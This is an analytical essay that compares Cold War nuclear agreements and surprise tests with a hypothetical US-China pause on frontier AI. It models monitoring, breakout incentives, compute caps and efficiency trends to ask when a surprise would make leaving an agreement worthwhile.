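The commissioners disagreed. On 9 November, Lilienthal sent Truman *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum in which he and two colleagues opposed developing the bomb for the time being. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and develop the bomb if that failed. Truman's government never made that approach. The State Department thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept a workable system of control.

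The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. McMahon wrote to Truman that catastrophe was all but certain if Russia got it first. Neither argument depended on the bomb being militarily useful. A commission study concluded that hydrogen bombs, unless very large, would devastate little more ground than atomic bombs made from the same materials. John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, complained that the military had seen no need for such a weapon before 23 September.

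Truman tried to keep this debate secret, although the commissioners had urged him to tell the public about the new weapon and had called his September announcement "a good precedent". A senator mentioned the bomb on television on 1 November, and by mid-January it was front-page news. On 31 January 1950, Lilienthal, Acheson and the Defense Secretary, Louis Johnson, met Truman at the White House and gave him a recommendation to proceed with the weapon. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press. Acheson had said that pressure from Congress made delay impossible, and Truman told them there was now so much excitement that he had no choice.

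Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb came 130 days after he announced the Soviet atomic test. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

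### How much the Soviet test explains

Truman faced other pressures besides the Soviet test. The Communists had just won the civil war in China, and the US government had already been planning to make more atomic bombs before the test. Young and Schilling, in *Super Bomb*, trace the dispute over the hydrogen bomb to the competing interests of the commission, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. The commissioners did not learn until 2 February that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, so his case may help to explain the order in March but probably not the decision on 31 January.

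American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet programme either, since Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), the physicist Herbert York answered this objection by arguing that the United States could have waited until it detected the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, then started a large programme with better science behind it. On this view, Oppenheimer's committee was basically right that the United States could safely hold back. But York knew when the Soviet test had taken place, while Truman had to decide without knowing when it would come.

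The test's clearest effect was to turn a neglected research idea into an urgent national decision within about two weeks. It also contributed to a much wider build-up. On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered a review of national strategy. The review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which called for a huge increase in military spending.

### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

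The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had shaken American confidence a year earlier, so a government that feared it was falling behind could evidently still accept restraint.

The nuclear testing moratorium was a set of parallel political promises with no treaty and no inspectors. President Eisenhower declared that the United States would consider itself free to test from the start of 1960, although it did not do so. Moscow had promised not to test unless the Western powers did, and France, an American ally outside the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

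The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made, at around 50 megatons. President Kennedy later said that the Soviets had secretly prepared for many months while their diplomats were negotiating in Geneva.

The United States was only partly ready. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests, which could include much larger weapons, required ships, aircraft and a site in the Pacific. They did not start until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. In a speech on 2 March, Kennedy offered to call them off if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would sign a test ban with inspections, as NZPA-Reuter's *"Test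 Or Treaty" Offer* reported. He also said he had been determined not to rush into imitating the Soviet tests, but preparations had continued at full speed, according to Footage Farm's *Presidential Speech* (1962). The United States could accept this delay because it already had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and a few months of Soviet testing did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

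The moratorium collapsed because the Soviet Union resumed testing, not because of a surprise technical advance. The surprise was how much the Soviet Union had prepared while the United States was holding back. Khrushchev had other reasons to test. He was confronting the West over Berlin, where the wall had gone up in August 1961, and relations had soured since the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960. His generals also wanted new warheads to offset America's lead in missiles.

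The collapse also changed what the United States would accept next. In *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, Kennedy (1962) insisted that an international body be able to inspect suspicious tremors on site to tell explosions from earthquakes. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) said the country would stay ready to test and would never again accept an indefinite moratorium.

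The three governments could not agree on inspections, so in August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Each side could monitor the banned tests largely from outside the other's territory. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept its laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing. The treaty was therefore narrower than the moratorium but easier to verify, and it left the United States less exposed to another sudden resumption of testing.

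### China's test of 1964

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. It had refused to join the 1963 test ban treaty, so it broke no promise. In August, American intelligence analysts had judged a test unlikely before the end of the year, but in late September Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned publicly that one might come soon, so the date was not much of a surprise to Washington. Analysts were more surprised that the bomb used enriched uranium, because they had expected plutonium.

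None of the three original parties to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left it after China tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere in 1964. The American and Soviet arsenals were vastly larger than China's, and both countries could go on testing underground, so they gave up little by staying in the treaty. Before the test, American officials had considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it.

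Governments also began to work harder to stop other countries from following China. President Johnson appointed a panel under Roswell Gilpatric, a former Pentagon official, which in January 1965 urged a much stronger effort against proliferation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968, nearly four years after the test. It allowed the five countries that had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons, and required all other members to do without them. China could therefore join as a recognised nuclear power, but it did not join until 1992.

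The NPT might have come about without China's test. Ireland had been promoting the idea at the UN since 1958, and Moscow wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The superpowers settled their main disagreement only after Washington dropped plans for a NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germans. China's test made the problem more urgent, but it also encouraged India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, to approve preliminary work on nuclear explosives soon afterwards. India later refused to sign the NPT.

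### India's test of 1974

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and described it as peaceful. American intelligence did not anticipate the test. The NPT had been in force for four years, but India had not joined it. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India argued that the test was consistent with that understanding.

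Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States reacted more mildly at first and kept supplying fuel for an Indian power station. In 1975 seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting privately in London. This forum could include France, an important supplier that, like India, had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common export guidelines in early 1978. That year Congress passed a law requiring most buyers of American nuclear fuel and reactors to open all their nuclear sites to inspection.

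India's test was an important cause of the tighter export rules, but exporters were also worried about other sales. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, both of which can yield material for bombs, and France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. A committee of NPT members had been drafting a list of controlled exports since 1971. The tighter rules did not reverse India's progress or stop Pakistan, which had started a weapons programme in 1972, but they probably made both programmes slower and more expensive.

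### What separated collapse from tightening

The cases differ in whose weapons the restraint limited, how easily others could cut off supplies, and what governments did next.

| Surprise | Main restraint at stake | Whose weapons it limited | Could others deny supplies? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, 1949 | A proposal to forgo the hydrogen bomb | America's own, and perhaps Soviet ones | Hardly | Truman rejected the proposal |
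| Soviet resumption, 1961 | An informal halt to testing | Those of all three participants | No | The halt collapsed, and a narrower treaty followed in 1963 |
| Chinese test, 1964 | The 1963 treaty and efforts to stop the spread of weapons | The parties' own tests, and other countries' weapons | Hardly | The treaty held, and the NPT followed in 1968 |
| Indian test, 1974 | The NPT | Almost entirely other countries' | Yes, in part | Suppliers tightened exports |

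The most important difference is probably whose weapons the restraint applied to. The NPT and the export guidelines required little of the countries that already had large arsenals, so a newcomer's test gave those countries a reason to tighten the rules. Forgoing the hydrogen bomb would have restricted the United States' own weapons while it faced its main rival. An AI agreement between the United States and China would also restrict each country while it faced its main rival, so 1949 and 1961 are the closer precedents for a surprise by either of them. The tests of 1964 and 1974 are better guides to a surprise by a third country, as long as that country remains well behind.

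A binding agreement seems to help, but these cases cannot show how much. The informal moratorium collapsed, while the 1963 treaty survived China's test and the NPT survived India's. But each test came from a weaker country that had never joined that treaty, so neither treaty faced a surprise from a close rival that had joined.

Bringing the newcomer into the agreement was useful but not essential. The NPT was open to China, but China took 24 years to join, and the treaty gained members in the meantime without either China or India. An AI agreement could perhaps also last with a rival outside it, but only if that rival could not overtake its members.

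Denying supplies worked best when several countries controlled something the newcomer still needed. The suppliers had this leverage over India. Moscow had withdrawn its nuclear help from China by 1960, but China finished the bomb without it. In 1949, the Joint Committee's staff director saw no reason to think a shortage of raw materials would hold back the Soviet programme. Suppliers of advanced chips might have some leverage over a newcomer in AI, though less over one that has already bought the chips or can make its own.

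These comparisons are suggestive at best, because four cases are too few to separate this many possible causes. A different choice of cases might also lead to a different conclusion. The interwar naval treaties and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, limited their parties' own weapons for years before they ended. The four cases are not independent either, since China's test helped to cause India's. None of them involved a close rival making a surprise advance while a binding agreement was limiting both sides, which is the situation that matters most for AI.

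### How AI differs in speed and ownership

Nuclear rivals had more time to respond. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Truman's 130-day deliberation would have used up more than half of that. The deliberation did the United States little harm because a hydrogen bomb was still years away, and one commissioner told Congress that the debate had not seriously delayed the work at Los Alamos. Finke also reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, so a rival that already had the chips could build one in the time Truman took to decide. The NPT and the suppliers' guidelines each took nearly four years, and an AI agreement that took that long to adjust to a surprise would be useless.

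Faster responses may also shorten a surprise lead. American companies answered R1 with models they were already preparing, whereas the United States needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. If a party to an AI agreement could catch up within weeks, it would have less reason to leave when a rival surprised it. But it could catch up that quickly only if the agreement let it keep the necessary chips, staff and research.

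AI is also harder to observe. The Soviet test left radioactive dust across the northern hemisphere, but training a model leaves no comparable trace. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has distinctive facilities, while military and civilian AI are often the same thing. Checking compliance could therefore expose a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI systems.

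Companies would have to take part in an AI agreement because they own most frontier AI. In 1949 the American government owned the bombs and the factories that made them, but individual scientists and politicians still got Truman to consider the hydrogen bomb. This kind of pressure therefore doesn't require private ownership, though private ownership would probably add to it. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to meet any conditions that would loosen an agreement's limits, regardless of what those conditions were for. Vaynman and Volpe are more hopeful. They argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join their cartel, such as access to government contracts.

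The suppliers' talks of the 1970s are the best of the four cases for judging this disagreement, because nuclear exports were a business. Commercial interests weakened the guidelines but did not prevent them. France and West Germany, which had reactors and fuel plants to sell, resisted a rule that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, and the group did not adopt such a rule until 1992.

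## Working out when a surprise makes leaving worthwhile

The Cold War offers no direct precedent for a surprise between close rivals under a binding agreement, but a formal model can show what each side would have to weigh. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development for three years. The leader is six months ahead when the pause begins, and either country could secretly continue development.

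Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose most of the numbers for illustration. The size of the lead and the time the follower would need to close it come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are also judgements. The results are therefore not forecasts for the United States and China, but they show which quantities a surprise would change and roughly how much change an agreement could withstand.

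### The four outcomes and their values

Each government either pauses or advances, so there are four possible outcomes for it. Gan values them in arbitrary units, which are the same for both countries:

- Cooperation (C) is worth 2.5. Both countries pause.
- An unanswered breakout (T) is worth 3.2. The country advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time.
- A race (R) is worth 1.0. Both countries advance.
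- Waiting (S) is worth 0.6. The country keeps its promise while its rival advances.

These values assume that surviving is worth 1 and that full control over what happens afterwards is worth another 4. The two countries expect to share that control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

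This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0 each.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

A country that breaks out is gambling that its rival will find out too late to respond, in which case it gets 3.2. If the rival finds out within the response window, the rival restarts its own programme and the two end up in a race worth 1.0 to each. The threat to restart is believable because the rival gets 1.0 from racing but only 0.6 from waiting.

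Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would turn up a breakout in progress. Over a window of w months, the chance that monitoring misses the breakout altogether is e^(−mw). A country does at least as well by complying as by cheating when

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

The left side is what a successful breakout would gain over a race, multiplied by the chance of success. The right side is what the country already gains over a race by complying. Taking natural logarithms gives

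m × w ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

The value 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is. Dividing it by the length of the window in months gives the monthly rate of findings an agreement needs from its monitoring, which is about 0.032 for a 12-month window.

Even monitoring this weak deters cheating, because a country loses 1.5 if its breakout fails and gains only 0.7 if it succeeds. Such monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and would have only a 32% chance of finding one within the window.

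Monitoring also costs each country money and effort, equal to 27 units for a rate of one finding a month. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 units more than a race, neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed doesn't exceed this rate, so the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so the agreement holds then.

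Officials may find it hard to accept an agreement under which a breakout would succeed 68% of the time, even if no sensible government would attempt one. By the same formula, cutting that chance to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would agree to. An agreement of this kind works by making cheating not worth the risk, so it offers little protection against a government that cheats anyway.

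### What a surprise changes

Suppose the follower releases an unexpectedly good model soon after the pause begins, and the leader's officials discover that the follower has as much compute as they do. It is still six months behind, but it could now catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. The monitoring needed rises to 0.383/4.4 = 0.087 findings a month, well above the ceiling of 0.0556. Monitoring at that rate would leave each country with about 0.15, much less than the 1.0 it would get from a race, so cooperation fails even though the follower has not cheated.

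Gan calculates the 4.4-month window and finds that it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But the paper compares two different rivals, not one rival that turns out to be stronger than it looked. The figures of 0.087 and 0.15, and their application to a surprise, extend the paper's arithmetic and are not results that Gan reports.

The leader in this example leaves because its rival now has a better chance of getting away with cheating, and both governments know it. The leader has no new desire to cheat itself. Reassurances about the rival's good conduct so far would not help much, because the leader is worried about what the rival will do next.

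The window depends heavily on how the follower makes progress. In the baseline case, 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to finish mostly through its own research. This is why a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months to respond. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down in the same way.

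Gan also works out some cases in between, keeping the follower six months behind. The monitoring figures below are 0.383 divided by each window.

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Window at the start (months) | Findings needed per month | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (baseline) | 12.0 | 0.032 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 0.042 | 8.0 |
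| 0.42 | 7.6 | 0.050 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 6.0 | 0.064 | Never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | 0.087 | Never |

How a rival built a surprising model may therefore matter more than how good the model is. If Moonshot made Kimi K3 largely by distilling American models, as the White House alleged, K3 is weak evidence that China could overtake a paused United States. It would be much stronger evidence if it came mostly from original research. *America First*, an essay written after K3's release, finds it plausible that slowing American developers would slow foreign open models too, but admits this is speculation.

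Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the ceiling to 0.111 findings a month, which is above 0.087, so an agreement with the equal-compute rival becomes possible again, and each country gets about 1.3. But by Gan's formula for the window, the monitoring needed with this rival would pass even the higher ceiling after about five months. If the surprise came a year into the pause, the window would be only 2.4 months, and the cost would have to fall by about two-thirds to save the agreement at all.

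Discovering that the rival is equally capable would be worse, because any secret advance would then put it ahead at once. The window for cooperation therefore depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If the lead must equal the first 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation between equals is possible until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation is never possible.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

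A pause of this kind stops research but not the building of data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. A country that breaks out 12 months into the pause starts with the same models it had on the first day, but can improve them twice as fast.

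As a result, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout, so anyone watching only the models would miss the change. The catch-up time reaches the minimum of 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need.

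A smaller surprise can therefore break the agreement later in the pause. At the start, a surprise would have to shorten the window by more than five months. By month 18 the window is 7.1 months, and losing about a week would be enough. An agreement could survive a shock on the scale of R1 in its first months and then collapse after a minor one in its second year.

Cooperation would stay possible for longer if both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, or if monitoring cost less. The shared research would make cooperation safer and so worth more. Gan illustrates this by cutting the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which moves the last date when cooperation is possible to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead moves it to month 31.8. That month is the limit of the calculation rather than the point where cooperation fails, because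 by then the pause would end on schedule before a country that cheated could catch up.

Delay, by contrast, makes the last possible date earlier. If the leader needed one month to restart its programme, that date would move from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needed two months, to month 10.9. Any notice period required before a party could respond to cheating would have the same effect.

### How much depends on the chosen values

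The dates depend heavily on how dangerous governments think a race would be. Gan's four values are based on a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but the technical scenario in the same paper uses 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

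So the agreement works best when governments fear a race but would still join one if they had to. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result about competing companies. If the danger continues after they stop, higher overall risk can prolong the race, because companies that already expect disaster have little left to lose. Risk restrains them when it grows as the technology advances.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. A surprising release is nothing like that, since a lawful discovery could produce the same model as a violation. The four values give a rough idea of how sure a government should be before it acts. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that its rival is cheating, and that restarting would begin a race whether or not the suspicion is right. Restarting is worth 1.0. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the rival is cheating and 2.5 if it is not, so restarting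 is better only when

0.6q + 2.5(1 − q) < 1.0

This means q must be above about 79%. Gan does not make this calculation, and 79% is no more reliable than the values behind it. But when cooperation is worth much more than a race, a government probably should not leave merely because cheating is more likely than not. It also has some time to investigate, as long as the window stays open.

The model also simplifies by treating each country as a single actor with fixed values. It therefore leaves out pressure from Congress, which contributed a good deal to Truman's decision in 1950. A crude way to represent public anger is to lower the value of cooperation to the leader's government. Cutting that value from 2.5 to 2.25 is enough to make the agreement fail on the first day, because the monitoring needed to keep the leader from cheating rises to 0.0471 findings a month, while the most it will accept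 falls to 0.0463. Political pressure at home could therefore end an agreement even if the rival were no stronger than expected.

A surprise can also change the values in a way that helps cooperation. If the follower's success makes both countries expect the follower to win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, it has less reason to risk cheating, and Gan finds that cooperation becomes possible until month 25.7. This result depends on the leader's breakout taking a fixed 12 months to become decisive. If it also got faster as compute grew, the follower would have more to fear and the benefit would shrink or disappear.

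### Whether a temporary lead would be decisive

The value of 3.2 for an unanswered breakout assumes that a country that overtakes its paused rival wins full control. This is probably the most important assumption in the calculation. If a successful breakout won only three-quarters of that control, the same formula would value it at 2.4, less than the 2.5 from cooperating. Neither country would then want to cheat, even with no monitoring, and a shorter window would be no reason to leave.

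Gan acknowledges this weakness. In the baseline case, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen models, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. Even if the leader waits until the planned restart at month 36, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. A breakout is worthwhile only if the follower can do something decisive during its temporary lead.

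Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* argues that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that every month of lead would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that advocates of this view assert it more than they demonstrate it. He asks how a marginal lead in one model would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

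Bauschard's objection is strong when applied to today's models, since K3 led some rankings in July 2026 without giving China any evident military advantage. The objection is weaker for AI that can do most AI research by itself, because a short lead could then turn into a long one. A government deciding whether to leave an agreement should therefore consider both whether its rival might get ahead and what the rival could do with the lead before losing it.

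### How news about a rival affects caution

If an agreement collapses, how dangerous the race becomes depends partly on what each side knows about the other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that are already racing and must choose how much speed to give up for safety. Better information can make them more careful if it shows that they are far apart, since cutting corners would not change who wins, but less careful if it shows that they are close, since each then cuts corners to get in front.

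The size of this effect also depends on decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage in performance raises a state's chance of winning, and enmity, which is how much a state minds losing, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability, the leader's safety effort equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety effort of 0.5. If the leader learns that the gap is really 0.09, its effort falls to 0.1.

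In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy, because it stops weak states from taking risks to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

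Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as the opposite case, in which a public demonstration showed that two rivals were close and set off a race. The United States hurried its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. It still joined the 1958 testing moratorium despite the race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues concede was less dangerous than many other technology races.

Other work suggests the same about closeness. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if it is fairly weak or the rivalry is only moderate. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study pacts in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between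 the two countries is within a certain range, and a surprise could push the gap outside it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental evidence that losing ground makes competitors take more risks.

A close race does not always weaken the case for an agreement. If both governments expect a race between near equals to be more dangerous, avoiding it is worth more to them. Raising the chance of catastrophe in Gan's race from 40% to 50%, with everything else unchanged, reduces the minimum window from 6.89 to about 4.9 months. That would save agreements with moderately stronger rivals, though not quite one with the equal-compute rival, whose window is 4.4 months.

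### Whether compute matters more than months

These models mostly measure a lead by how far one country's AI is ahead of another's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one in November 2025, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put it at about seven to one a year later, with American developers six to nine months ahead.

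On this view, the United States could slow its research without falling behind because it has so much spare compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the United States gave up some of its lead to improve safety, it could later match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute for research as China and pull ahead again. It could use the rest of its compute to run AI systems across the economy and the armed forces.

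The reserve would be large. If China's compute is counted as one unit and America's as nine, and China spent half a unit on research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already made a similar distinction after R1, arguing that China could build competitive models with less compute, because training uses only part of a company's supply, but could not deploy AI as widely.

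If Parrack is right, a surprise like R1 or K3 is a poor reason to leave an agreement. An impressive model shows what a rival can build once, but it is weak evidence of how many copies the rival can run or how fast it can improve them. Parrack adds that a lead in models is fragile, since a rival could erase it overnight by stealing the weights or copying the methods. Slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security.

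A ninefold compute advantage looks less safe in Gan's model, however. The baseline follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. A rival with a ninth of the leader's compute, using the same share of it for research as the leader, would work at about a third of the leader's speed. That falls between two rows of the table above, so the window at the start would be between 7.6 and 9.1 months, and cooperation would end between month 2.5 and month 8. With the 3.5-to-1 ratio between individual companies, the agreement might not be able to start. These comparisons are rough and neither author makes them, but they suggest that Gan's date of month 18.9 is optimistic for the United States and China.

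The American compute reserve that would allow a quick recovery from a Chinese breakout would also let the United States break out quickly itself. China might then refuse to join an agreement, or leave one early, for the same reason that a surprised United States would. Parrack's argument is mainly about pacing by the United States alone, in which case China has promised nothing and the problem is less acute.

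Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. This would matter most for research speed, because the largest American company would be competing with a whole country. It would reduce the American advantage in deployment less. If four American companies each matched a Chinese research effort of half a unit, the United States would still have 14 times as much compute left over as China.

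The second objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies catch up after American policymakers leave loopholes open. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, describes an investigation into whether chips belonging to Megaspeed, a data-centre operator based in Singapore, had reached China. Megaspeed denies that they did, but it rents computing power to Chinese customers, so China can already use some advanced chips without importing them. Croucher concludes that the United States should speed up. The case could equally support stricter enforcement, because officials can use a ninefold advantage to decide whether to stay in an agreement only if they can trust the figure.

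The third is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead and let China pull ahead. A large reserve of compute is the best protection against this if the United States can work out what China did and repeat it at greater scale, as American developers more or less did after R1. The reserve would help much less if China kept the method secret and was already using its AI to speed up its research. It would also have to be available for research at short notice, and chips that hospitals, banks and the armed forces had come to depend on might take weeks or months to free.

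## Choosing limits and members so that fewer surprises matter

The terms of an agreement partly determine which surprises can happen under it. The parties could limit the compute used to train any one model, the research their developers do, the capabilities their models show in tests, or the deployment of finished models. Each choice forbids some advances, allows others, and leaves some unnoticed.

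| What the agreement limits | Surprises it forbids | Surprises it allows | Surprises it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A model from a larger training run | A better model from a better method | A large run in an undeclared data centre |
| Research | A new training method | A useful discovery in an exempt field | A method that a few people find on ordinary computers |
| Measured capability | Any model above the limit, however its developer made it | The same capability at a much lower cost | An ability that the tests don't cover |
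| Deployment | The release of a powerful model | A powerful model that stays in-house | A private lead that grows for months |

None of these limits binds a non-party, so the parties also have to decide whose membership they cannot do without.

### Why a fixed compute cap leads to lawful surprises

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set this cap slightly below what models near the frontier needed at the time. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. How long the cap would prevent anyone from training a model like R1 depends on how fast training methods improve.

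*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 179 models' results on 38 tests into one scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, the paper compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta had used the same methods for every size within a generation, so the differences between sizes showed the effect of compute alone. The paper attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

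At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP on the day of signing will fit under a 10^24 cap after

ln(10^26 / 10^24) / ln(6) = 4.61 / 1.79 ≈ 2.6 years

The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Years until a 10^26 model fits under the cap | Years until R1 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Illustration of slower research | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | Older estimate, used by Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 1.3 |
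| 6 times | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 9 times | Their estimate for the most efficient models | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 20 times | Illustration of faster research | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A low cap does delay the point at which a surprise matters. Until better methods close the hundredfold gap, any new model trained from scratch under the cap will be weaker than the 10^26 model people already use, and so is unlikely to frighten anyone. A cap set at the current frontier has no such buffer, so the first good idea after signing could produce a record-breaking model. On the scale Ho and colleagues use, leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 of that. Freezing compute at the frontier would therefore have removed less than half of the progress.

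A per-model cap also steers developers towards this kind of surprise, because it does not limit their total computing. A company with 10^26 FLOP available in a year could no longer use it all on one model, but it could do 100 training runs at the cap or 10,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. Better methods would be its only lawful way to get ahead, and rivals might not see that work until the company released a model.

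Efficiency also rises unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Rivals could easily mistake a jump like that for cheating.

### Whether efficiency would rise more slowly or faster

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year, mostly because the estimates from the three Llama generations differ so much. An agreement would also change the rate.

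It could fall because some methods are only very useful in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Under a low cap, developers would get less from such techniques and might never discover them. Davidson thinks this effect matters little to whether AI could rapidly improve itself. It could matter more under a cap, which would keep every run small for years.

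The rate could also rise as AI takes over more of the research. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Since February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute also lowers loss, so better methods may not explain the whole change, but a treaty that assumed the older trend would already be out of date.

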